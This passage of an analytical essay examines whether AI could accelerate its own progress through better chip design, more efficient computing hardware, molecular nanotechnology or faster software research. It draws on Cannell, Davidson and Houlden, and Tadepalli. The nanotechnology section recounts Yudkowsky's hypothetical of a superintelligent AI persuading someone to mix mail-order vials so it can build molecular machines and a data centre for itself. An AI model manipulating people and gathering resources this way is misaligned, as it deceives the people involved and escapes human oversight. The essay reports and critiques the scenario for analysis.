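OpenAI has made a stronger claim but published no measurements to support it. In October 2025, when the company announced that it was developing a chip with Broadcom, its president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI's models had greatly reduced the area of some components. He also said that human experts would have found the same improvements, but might have needed another month. If Brockman is right, AI saved time on a design that people could have produced anyway, which would help shorten a chip generation but would not increase what each generation achieves.

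Test results on complete design tasks go out of date quickly. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers published *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, a set of 783 problems in writing, checking and correcting circuit code. The best models at the time solved at most 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. Models have improved a good deal since then, so this score is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

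In *Design Conductor* (2026), the start-up Verkor reports that an AI agent took 12 hours to design a processor, going from a 219-word description to a finished layout. The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, and the company compares its performance to that of an Intel laptop chip from around 2011. The design uses a simulated 7-nanometre process meant for university teaching and research. No factory offers that process, so nobody can test the layout as a physical chip. A modern AI chip is also far larger and has to work with very fast memory and thousands of other chips.

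These examples suggest that AI could shorten architecture, layout and verification from months to days. None measures how much sooner a finished AI chip reached a data centre, which is what generation time depends on.

### Better designs and better processes

New designs could use up some of the remaining headroom without a new manufacturing process, and past gains suggest that design matters a great deal. In 2023 Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, broke down a thousandfold increase in the AI performance of a single NVIDIA chip over about ten years. He attributed 16-fold to simpler number formats, 12.5-fold to instructions that do more work at once, 2-fold to skipping calculations with zeros and only 2.5-fold to better manufacturing.

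NVIDIA can't repeat most of these gains, though. Number formats have already shrunk to 4 bits, and the 200-fold estimate compares chips at the same format, so it excludes any gain from shrinking them further. Larger instructions spread the energy used to fetch each instruction over more calculations, so they can save at most the energy that fetching uses. Dally's figures also measure speed, and the chips used more power by the end of the period, so their energy efficiency improved less than their speed.

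Comparing chips at the same number format gives a lower figure. NVIDIA made its H100 and the later B200 on closely related versions of one TSMC process. Based on the chips' published speed and power, the B200 performs about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100. The chips are about two years apart, and at that rate design improvements alone would take roughly ten years to make chips ten times as efficient.

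Better layouts alone could not bring chips close to the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate as the CMOS limit. Designers can reduce the number of transistors that switch and wires that charge in each operation, and can shorten the wires by moving parts closer together. The rest of the improvement would have to come mostly from materials and manufacturing, which largely determine the energy per transistor switch, the capacitance of the wires and the lowest usable voltage.

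Suppose, for illustration, that the 200-fold headroom consists of a 10-fold gain from better designs and a 20-fold gain from better processes. TSMC says that its 2-nanometre process uses 25% to 30% less power than its 3-nanometre process at the same speed, which makes chips about 1.4 times as efficient. If each new process brings the same improvement, a 20-fold gain takes about nine of them. New processes currently arrive every two and a half to three years, so nine would take 22 to 27 years.

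If AI reduced the gap to one year, the nine processes would take nine years. The design improvements could happen at the same time and would take a little over four years, assuming a one-year minimum per doubling. Automated research could therefore use up most of the design gains first, after which manufacturing would limit further progress, even if the AIs had already worked out what the later processes should look like.

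AI is already speeding up some of the computing behind chip manufacturing. Before a factory can print a circuit, software must calculate the pattern on each mask, the stencil that the light passes through. When NVIDIA introduced its cuLitho software in 2023, the company said a mask that took two weeks to calculate would take one night. In 2024 it said generative AI could double the speed again. These are NVIDIA's own figures, and the comparison is with older processors, so most of the gain comes from faster chips rather than from AI.

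Saving two weeks on a corrected mask is useful, but the wafers that use the mask still spend 14 to 20 weeks in the factory. To introduce nine processes much faster than one a year, engineers would have to shorten the factory stage, or use AI to skip several intermediate processes and risk a much larger change each time.

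## Whether superintelligence would quickly build far better computers

So far AI has been improving chips of roughly today's kind, made in roughly today's factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, expects a more abrupt change. In a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, he imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades someone to mix the vials they send back. The proteins assemble into crude molecular machines, which build better machines. He guessed that this might take about a week from when the AI could first work out how proteins fold. The AI could also use such machines to build itself a new data centre.

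The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the kind of computer in this scenario. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), he argued that protein design would open a path to devices with every atom placed by design, including much better computers. He worked out a design for such a computer in his book *Nanosystems* (1992).

The strong form of the claim is that an AI that surpasses human researchers would soon run on computers many orders of magnitude better than ours. For this to be true, physics must permit such computers, and they must suit the arithmetic that AI uses. The AI must also design them mostly by thinking and build them quickly with existing tools. Far better computers could be possible without coming soon, and a fast takeoff might not need them, though people often don't separate these questions.

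### Drexler's mechanical computer

Drexler's machine computes with sliding rods about a nanometre wide. A knob on one rod acts as a logic gate by either blocking a second rod that crosses it or letting it slide past. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), the benchmark design has a million gates and 10,000 registers (each assumed to store one bit) and fits in a cube 400 nanometres across. It executes about a billion instructions per second on 60 billionths of a watt, or 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule. Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip, performs about 7 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule.

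Each gate in the design loses 0.013 zeptojoules per cycle (a zeptojoule is 10^−21 J). The gates can lose less than the Landauer limit, which is 2.9 zeptojoules per erased bit at room temperature, because they do not erase any bits. The rods slide back to where they started, and most of the energy that moved them returns to the drive system.

The registers do erase information. The million gates together use 13 of the 60 billionths of a watt. If the registers use the rest, each loses about 4.7 zeptojoules per cycle, or 1.6 times the Landauer minimum.

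The comparison with Rubin is loose because an instruction in a general-purpose processor is not the same as a multiplication in an AI chip. A rough calculation from the same figures gives a closer comparison. A multiplier with 344 gates, the larger of the two 8-bit designs mentioned earlier, would lose 4.5 zeptojoules in its gates and about 38 in eight registers that hold the result. That gives 2.4 × 10^19 multiplications per joule, close to the ceiling that Forethought derived from the Landauer limit. To be more efficient than that, the machine would have to avoid clearing its registers too. Freitas reports that Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, suggested nearly reversible operations could reduce the energy lost by at least two more orders of magnitude.

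The design has drawbacks even in theory. It computes by moving atoms, which are much heavier than electrons, so Freitas expects electronic devices to switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. A cubic centimetre packed with these machines would do the work of millions of today's AI chips, but it would also give off about a megawatt of heat.

The figures are calculations for a device that exists only as a design, and they could be wrong by a lot. They still seem good enough to support the argument that physics permits far better computers, because the design would beat current chips by three to six orders of magnitude.

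### Is the brain already near the limit?

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the brain was about 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the practical limits of hardware efficiency. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, thinks there is much less room than that for any computer we know how to build. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell 2022) explains why the size of the gap matters for takeoff. If it is 6 OOMs, an AI that matches the brain's efficiency can still improve its hardware by that much, and an intelligence explosion might do so quickly. If the brain is already close to the limits, an AI that matches it has little room left to improve.

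Cannell's main calculation concerns wires, which take up most of the brain and most of a chip. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit across each tile costs as much as switching a reliable one-electron device. That is about one electronvolt (eV), or roughly 10^−19 J. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, which is 10^18 nanometres, and an average wire carries about 10 bits per second. Its minimum power for signalling is then

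10 bits per second × 10^18 nm × 10^−19 J per bit per nm = 1 watt.

The brain runs on about 10 watts. Cannell adds a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, the connections where one neuron acts on another, and concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for its size.

The tile model also predicts that a chip's wires use about 100 femtojoules (10^−13 J) per bit per millimetre, which is close to what engineers measure. Cannell takes this as strong support for the model.

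*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise that the brain is near those limits. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and stopping it can recover the energy that set it moving.

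In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, a reader with a background in physics objected to the tiles themselves. A wire on a chip loses energy because each signal charges it and the charge then drains away. The loss equals the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the voltage squared. At one volt and a typical capacitance of 1.3 × 10^−10 farads per metre, the loss is 130 femtojoules per millimetre, so the ordinary theory fits real chips just as well as the tiles do.

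The two theories give different results at lower voltages. At a tenth of a volt, Cannell's figure falls tenfold, to 10 femtojoules, and he thinks even that would need complex error correction. The capacitor formula gives 1.3 femtojoules, at which the brain's wiring would need about 13 milliwatts instead of a watt. Reliability would not obviously suffer, because the wire has to be reliable only as a whole, not at every nanometre, and random thermal fluctuations on a millimetre of it amount to about 0.2 millivolts.

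Another reader gave Ethernet as a counterexample. A fast connection sends 10 billion bits per second through 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end, or 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This counts somewhat against treating the tile model as a law of nature, although a thick cable is a poor guide to the energy used by the tiny, resistive wires on a chip.

The disagreement over synapses is even larger. Cannell estimates that a synapse does something like an 8-bit multiplication with about 100,000 charged particles, which would take at least 6,000 eV. According to the LessWrong reply, a digital circuit could do the same job by erasing at most 16 bits, which would take 0.32 eV. The table lists both numbers with others from earlier sections, converted to the same unit.

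| Case | Energy per 8-bit operation |
|---|---|
| 16 bits erased at the Landauer limit (the reply to Cannell) | 0.32 eV |
| 49-gate multiplier, 30 k_B T per gate | 38 eV |
| 344-gate multiplier, 30 k_B T per gate | 270 eV |
| Best possible CMOS chip (Ho and colleagues' typical result) | 5,300 eV |
| Minimum for an analog synapse (Cannell) | 6,000 eV |
| The brain, at 10 watts and 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second | 60,000 to 600,000 eV |
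| Rubin, including site power | 900,000 eV |

Cannell's minimum is almost the same as the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for CMOS by a different method. The reply's minimum is about 19,000 times lower. Both can be right, because Cannell means the limit for conventional machines that throw away the energy stored in each bit, while his critic means the limit set by physics. When readers pressed him on this, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", and said he had never denied that exotic computers could eventually do better.

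Even on Cannell's terms, the brain is 10 to 100 times above the CMOS limit in the table, so "within an order of magnitude" looks a little generous. Yudkowsky objects more bluntly that a neuron pumps thousands of ions in and out to send one spike, and that it is hard to see how this could be close to any thermodynamic limit.

Cannell has a better point about memory. A model the size of a brain would have about 10^15 bits of connection strengths, and a GPU keeps these in memory chips a few centimetres from the processor. By his figure for wire energy, fetching all of them once takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain uses only 10 watts because it stores each connection strength where it uses it. Developers get around much of this problem by running many copies of the model at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. With 1,000 copies, fetching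 takes 300 watts per copy. A computer that did its arithmetic inside its memory would avoid most of this energy use.

Today's chips are probably a better starting point than the brain for modeling takeoff. By Cannell's count of the brain's operations, Rubin already comes close to the low end of the brain's energy efficiency. The important quantity now is how much more efficient chips can become, and estimating it doesn't require neuroscience.

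### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing is the main way around the Landauer limit. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0, and the lost information leaves as heat. A reversible gate outputs enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it has no fixed minimum energy per step.

Leftover information soon fills the memory, though, and erasing it would dissipate energy again. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 how to avoid this. The machine computes an answer, copies it, and then runs the whole computation backwards until its scratch memory is blank again. This roughly doubles the number of steps.

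AI's arithmetic suits reversible computing fairly well. Most of it consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. This loses no information as long as the two numbers are still in memory, because subtracting their product restores the old total. Rounding a result or setting negative values to zero discards information, which a reversible chip would have to either store or spend energy erasing.

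Reversible logic alone saves little if the circuit still dumps its charge on every cycle. A conventional chip connects a wire straight to the power supply and wastes half of CV² each time, where C is capacitance and V is voltage. If the supply instead raises its voltage slowly, over a time T, the loss is only about

(RC/T) × CV²,

where R is the circuit's resistance. This is adiabatic switching, and it works when T is much longer than RC. A ramp that lasts 20 times RC cuts the loss tenfold. A 4,000-fold cut, the theoretical maximum that FirstPrinciples, a science magazine, reports for reversible chips, would need a ramp of 8,000 times RC. Very slow circuits also leak current for longer during each operation, so at some point slowing down stops helping.

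Saving energy this way therefore makes each chip slower, so buyers need more chips to do the same work. Suppose that halving a chip's speed halves its energy per operation. For an H100 that costs $30,000 and uses $3,000 of electricity, doing the same work would take two chips at half speed and raise the total cost from $33,000 to $61,500. If the chip cost only $30, ten chips at a tenth of the speed would cost $300 and use $300 of electricity, reducing the total from $3,030 to $600. Slow, reversible chips make sense when hardware costs less than the power it uses, which is nowhere near true today.

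Scarce power strengthens the case for reversible computing less than one might expect. To get ten times the computation out of a 100-megawatt data centre this way, its owner would need 100 times as many chips, each running at a tenth of the speed. Reversible computing would then depend heavily on making more chips, which is the slowest of the feedback loops.

Energy-recovering circuits also typically add considerable overhead, which takes up area on the chip (Hanninen, Snider and Lent, 2014). Correcting errors requires some erasure too, because the machine has to discard the record of what went wrong. If one operation in 1,000 fails, that record averages only about 0.011 bits per operation, so the unavoidable heat is small. The circuits that detect errors are likely to add more overhead than the erasure does.

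Frank (2003) was much more optimistic, projecting that by mid-century reversible nanocomputers would be thousands of times more cost-effective than conventional ones for most demanding uses. His projection depends on devices that lose less energy at a given speed and on cheap ways to stack them in three dimensions. Michael Frank now works at Vaire, a London start-up trying to build reversible chips.

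### What the prototypes have done

Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, and Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply.

Other reports give figures that seem to conflict. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "recovery factors" of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. If these are ratios of conventional energy use to Ice River's, which is how the article describes the measurement, the capacitors saved 44% and the adder saved 29%. The adder's saving matches the 30%, and it is the relevant result because a bank of capacitors doesn't compute anything. Kahn (2025), writing in Fortune before the August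 test, reported Vaire's claim that the technology could halve the electricity used for many computations. Quantum Zeitgeist gives the same factor of two as the prediction from simulations.

A 29% saving is about what TSMC advertises for moving from its 3-nanometre to its 2-nanometre process. Ice River uses a much older 22-nanometre process, and its logic consists of simple parts such as adders and shift registers. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company deliberately kept the logic simple and put more work into the power supply. A second chip is meant to come closer to ordinary chips in performance, power and area.

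Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Its road map also includes the 4,000-fold gain, which Fanatical Futurist (2025) puts 10 or 15 years away. These dates may be optimistic, since Vaire needs to attract investors. A superintelligence might reach the 4,000-fold gain sooner, but the gain so far is 1.41-fold.

Analog chips have got further with AI itself. They store a network's weights as electrical conductances and use currents to multiply and add, so the weights never move. In 2023, Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported on a chip that reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Five of these chips held a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights, which was nearly as accurate as the software version. For that task, the team put the efficiency of the whole system at about 7 trillion operations per joule, with some of the processing done off the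 chips. Rubin achieves 7 trillion at 8 bits and 14 trillion at 4 bits, even counting the power used by the data centre around it. The measured efficiencies are therefore roughly equal, though analog computing may improve further because IBM's chip used an older manufacturing process.

Light can also do the multiplying. In 2025, the start-up Lightmatter described in *Nature* an optical processor that ran standard image and language networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It used 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, so it performed 0.8 trillion operations per joule, about half of Rubin's figure at 16 bits. Most of an optical processor's energy goes to converting signals between light and electronics and to the surrounding electronics, so claims about the efficiency of the optical step alone leave out most of the energy used.

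Superconducting circuits have the most striking efficiency figures but have shown the least practical benefit for AI. They carry current without resistance, but the usual kind works only at a few degrees above absolute zero. In 2021, Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University reported a 4-bit processor whose switches each used 1.4 zeptojoules. Refrigeration at that temperature takes about 1,000 joules for every joule the circuit releases, which brings the total energy use to around 1,400 zeptojoules per switch. The team estimated that its devices would still be about 80 times more efficient than good conventional ones. That estimate is for individual devices rather than whole machines, and a large AI model would also need large, dense superconducting memories that nobody has built.

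None of these machines has beaten the best conventional chips at running a large AI model. This is weak evidence about their limits, because they have received much less funding than GPUs. But it does suggest that turning a very efficient component into a useful computer takes a lot of engineering time.

### Could thinking alone get there?

Molecular computers would be harder to turn from a design into a working machine than reversible CMOS chips, because no existing factory could make them. A reversible CMOS chip can be made in an existing factory, which supplies tested models of how its transistors behave. A designer who thought a thousand times faster than people could make good use of those models. No such models exist for the rods in Drexler's molecular computers, so the AI would have to rely on simulating the atoms.

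Each of Drexler's gates occupies about 16 cubic nanometres, which at the density of diamond holds up to about 2,800 atoms. The computation required by one of the standard methods for accurate quantum chemistry grows with the seventh power of the size of the problem, so going from 28 atoms to 2,800 multiplies it by 10^14. Some approximations need far less computation, and Drexler chose stiff, simple parts so that small errors in the calculations would not matter much. A superintelligence would surely find better approximations. But, as with new chip materials, people or machines would still have to check the simulations by experiment.

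Making the parts is the harder problem. According to Freitas, by the late 1990s engineers had made an abacus at IBM with single molecules as beads, which a microscope tip pushed one at a time, and a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across. The 1997 MIT Technology Review article *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* argued that molecular manufacturing broke no physical law and was probably "a few decades away". Nearly three decades later, no machine can yet build Drexler's computer.

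One step of Yudkowsky's story has since come true. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the folded shapes of most proteins, and biologists now routinely design new ones, but no molecular factory has followed. This shows how much of the work lay in the steps he describes only briefly. It doesn't refute him, since AlphaFold is not a superintelligence and predicting a shape is easier than designing a machine.

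Critics of the story argue that those steps would take years of laboratory work even if a superintelligence did the thinking, because hardly any laboratories are equipped for the relevant chemistry. Defenders answer that the slowness of known methods is weak evidence about the methods a far better mind would find. This reply has some merit, but it can't be tested, and it could be used to defend any timetable.

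As with test wafers, the time needed depends heavily on how many experiments must be done one after another. Suppose getting from ordered DNA to a working molecular factory takes 50 sequential rounds of experiments. At two weeks a round, including the time to make and ship the DNA, that is nearly two years. An AI that needed only five rounds would finish in ten weeks. Nobody knows which number is closer. Finishing in five rounds would require a theory of unfamiliar molecular machinery that is almost always right the first time, and most chip projects don't get everything right the first time even with mature factory models.

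Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a related point in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson doubted that any small group or single machine could soon make everything it needed, because modern production depends on trade between huge numbers of specialists. Chipmaking is an especially good example. Yudkowsky's side answers that molecular machines would not need ASML or TSMC, since they would make their own parts from common atoms. If that worked, it would remove Hanson's objection, but it is the part of the plan with the least evidence.

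So "weeks" looks implausible, while "several years after superintelligence" is hard to rule out.

### Does takeoff depend on it?

The AI that designs the new computers already surpasses human researchers, so it must have reached that level on ordinary chips. Takeoff as Davidson measures it, which ends when AI could readily do all cognitive tasks, would be over or nearly over before the first nanocomputer ran. Better computers therefore can't explain how the AI became capable enough to invent them, though they could have a huge effect on what happened next.

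AI also doesn't have to match the brain's energy efficiency to matter. Cannell writes that if we knew how the brain learns, about 1,000 GPUs could run about 1,000 brain-sized agents at roughly a kilowatt each. That is 100 times the brain's power, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each agent's electricity would cost less than $900 a year. Readers of *Brain Efficiency* pressed him on this point, and one compared the brain to a bird, which flies further per calorie than a plane but can't get a person across the Atlantic by tonight.

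Cannell mainly wants to rule out a narrower scenario, in which an AI improves itself by many orders of magnitude within hours or days on the hardware it was trained on, and then builds nanotechnology. His energy argument applies to the hardware half of that scenario. For the software half, he relies on the view that the brain's software is also fairly efficient, and he concedes that this case is "softer and less quantitative".

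His critics also point out that an argument from limits has to rule out every route to a fast takeoff, since one would be enough. Even without a hardware breakthrough, an AI could use more chips, more power or better algorithms. Yudkowsky has often said that his case for danger does not rest on nanotechnology.

If molecular manufacturing were developed, it might matter more for making computers cheaper than for making them more energy-efficient. Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of owning and running an H100. Machines that could copy themselves from cheap materials could reduce the other 90%.

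## Whether software progress can accelerate on fixed hardware

A software feedback loop can work without better chips, because a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading AI system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

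### Two doublings through the loop

A larger workforce speeds up research, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine the two effects in a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here r is the returns to research, and p measures how much extra AI labour speeds up research. The median estimate of p is 0.3. This is the product of 0.6, which allows for duplicated work, and 0.5, which is labour's share of software research. Computation for experiments makes up the other half. Doubling the number of AI researchers therefore multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

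One paper assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. In its median case, full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days.

Suppose r is 2. After the first doubling, the larger workforce multiplies the pace by 1.23 and the greater difficulty divides it by 1.11. The second doubling takes 10.3 days, and the third would take 9.3.

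Now suppose r is 0.6. The workforce grows by just as much, but the greater difficulty divides the pace by 1.41. The second doubling takes 13.1 days and the third 15.1.

The two cases diverge slowly. Forethought's toy model assumes that researchers never duplicate work or wait for experiments. In that model, an r of 2 would make each doubling take 29% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less.

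Software doubles here when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. An algorithm that makes each AI researcher smarter or faster also counts, but someone has to judge how many extra copies it is worth. Much of the disagreement about r comes from differences in that judgement.

### Do the returns exceed the threshold?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought's paper, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects such estimates from several fields. They consider Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition the most relevant. In that estimate, each doubling of research effort produced about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

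Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson estimate about 4 for algorithms in general, because the median algorithm improved by 28% a year while the programming workforce grew by about 7%. They advise treating this estimate with especially great caution.

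These figures mostly leave out techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, and progress that gives models new abilities rather than letting them do the same things with less computing power. Eth and Davidson think each could raise r by up to a factor of two, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

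Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and make the adjustments one at a time.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AIs | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
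| The easiest improvements are gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The fifth step matters most for fixed hardware. When researchers get a much larger stock of chips, they can look for algorithms that only work at that scale, where the easy improvements haven't been found yet. To estimate how much this has helped, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, using a method that held the level of performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden scale r down by the ratio of 9 to 16.

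The second step is the most speculative. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the AI workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. Without this step, the same calculation would give 0.6, and software progress would slow down after the initial jump.

In an appendix, they check what happens if only running costs count, and get an r between 1 and 2. That check leaves out the last three rows of the table, and applying the same proportional cuts as those rows would lower r to about 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for acceleration on fixed chips therefore depends heavily on AIs becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

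Davidson and Houlden assume that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around a median of 1.2. This gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1, which is why they say progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate at first.

### How much progress in how little time

Even without acceleration, software could improve very quickly after automation. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but it would not make progress 900 times as fast.

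Estimates from five AI researchers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When they were asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. A simple formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AIs will already have found some of the easiest improvements.

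They then run many simulations with inputs drawn from their ranges. Each simulation holds compute constant and lowers r in equal steps until software reaches its ceiling, which they estimate is 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it happens within a year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

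These are years of overall AI progress, including progress from more compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of that progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone equals six years of software progress at the recent pace. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first version of ChatGPT.

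The next table uses their rule to show how much of this comes from acceleration. The calculation is illustrative and sets every input except r to its median. One year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software, and the ceiling is 88 doublings away.

| r at the start | Fastest doubling | Doublings in the first year | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.4 days (the first) | 8 | 1 |
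| Pace never changes | 11.4 days | 32 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 8.6 days | 35 | 4.4 |
| 3.6 | 19 minutes | 88 (the ceiling) | 11 |

In the median case, the pace of software progress peaks at about a third above its starting level, and the year's progress is only 10% more than if the pace had never changed. The eightfold jump from automation accounts for almost all of the speedup. "Three years of progress in one" is therefore quite likely even if software progress barely accelerates, but ten years in one requires strong acceleration and a distant ceiling.

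The last row also shows a weakness of the model, because a doubling time of 19 minutes is too short to train a new AI or even to test the last improvement properly. Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical speed limit at roughly one doubling of effective training compute per day. With a minimum doubling time of one day, software in the last row would take about five months to approach its ceiling, instead of three. That is still very fast, so the result does not depend on the unrealistically short doubling times.

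Training time could be a tighter limit, since a leading model now takes months to train. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still use ten times as much effective compute. Developers could also rely more on techniques that don't require training a model from scratch.

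Davidson and Houlden test this idea by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of software each time. This changes the probabilities in their table by at most two percentage points. But this version has no minimum training time either. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once each cycle of the feedback loop could not get any shorter.

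In another version of the simulation, AI takes over the research gradually over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, mainly because this version starts earlier, when Davidson and Houlden think returns are higher and the ceiling is further away. They regard all these numbers as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They cite two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

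### Why more copies may not be enough

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra AI copies. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do only some research tasks, and counts progress in efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much research work a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

His model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips constant. If only efficiency improves, humans become the bottleneck. As described earlier, unlimited AI labour raises output only about sixfold if half the tasks still need people.

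If only AI capability improves, the chips become the bottleneck. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more. AI may learn to do more and more of the tasks, but the chips still supply the labour of only 9,000 researchers, now spread over more tasks, so the company's total stays at 10,000. As before, a fixed workforce cannot sustain even exponential progress.

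Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if two separate returns are both above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β).

When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. As before, λ captures duplicated effort, β captures ideas getting harder to find, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

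### Measuring the two returns

Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli uses growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for research effort, where 0.69 would mean doubling every year. The result is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress can accelerate only if each doubling makes AI more than 2 times as efficient.

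Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories but has released only overall shares. Tadepalli instead uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

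Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He then estimates how research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans.

More than half of the past growth in time horizons came from using more compute, which fixed chips would rule out, so he counts only the 46% that he attributes to software. Capability returns are then

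(k × software's share × growth of the time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort),

where a higher k means that less of the work is in very long tasks.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research effort per year | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of the time horizon per year | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
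| k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Using central values for the inputs, Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, then draws the inputs at random 200,000 times. In 95% of draws, efficiency returns fall between 0.45 and 2.52, and capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22.

In 49% of the draws, both returns exceed 1 and a software explosion occurs. No explosion occurs in the rest, where only the efficiency return is too low (37% of all draws), only the capability return is (7%), or both are (7%). Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it is only the share of draws that produce one when the inputs are chosen to span the published evidence.

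### Why efficiency is the weaker link

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's draws, because a shrinking human share has a large effect when tasks depend on each other. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of 2.5, so unlimited AI labour could achieve about 11 times as much. The same research only slightly more than doubles the available AI labour.

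The estimate for capability is not very secure. Tadepalli gets k from the 15 tasks in METR's set that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Real research projects can take months and are usually less well defined. Capability returns would stay above 1, at about 1.4, if either k were at the bottom of its range or σ were zero, but they would fall below 1 if both were that low.

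Efficiency has almost no such margin, and estimates of it differ by a factor of 13. The table also shows the efficiency returns each estimate would imply if research effort grows by 0.86 a year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Growth rate | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–25 | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
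| Compute to train language models, 2012–23 | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
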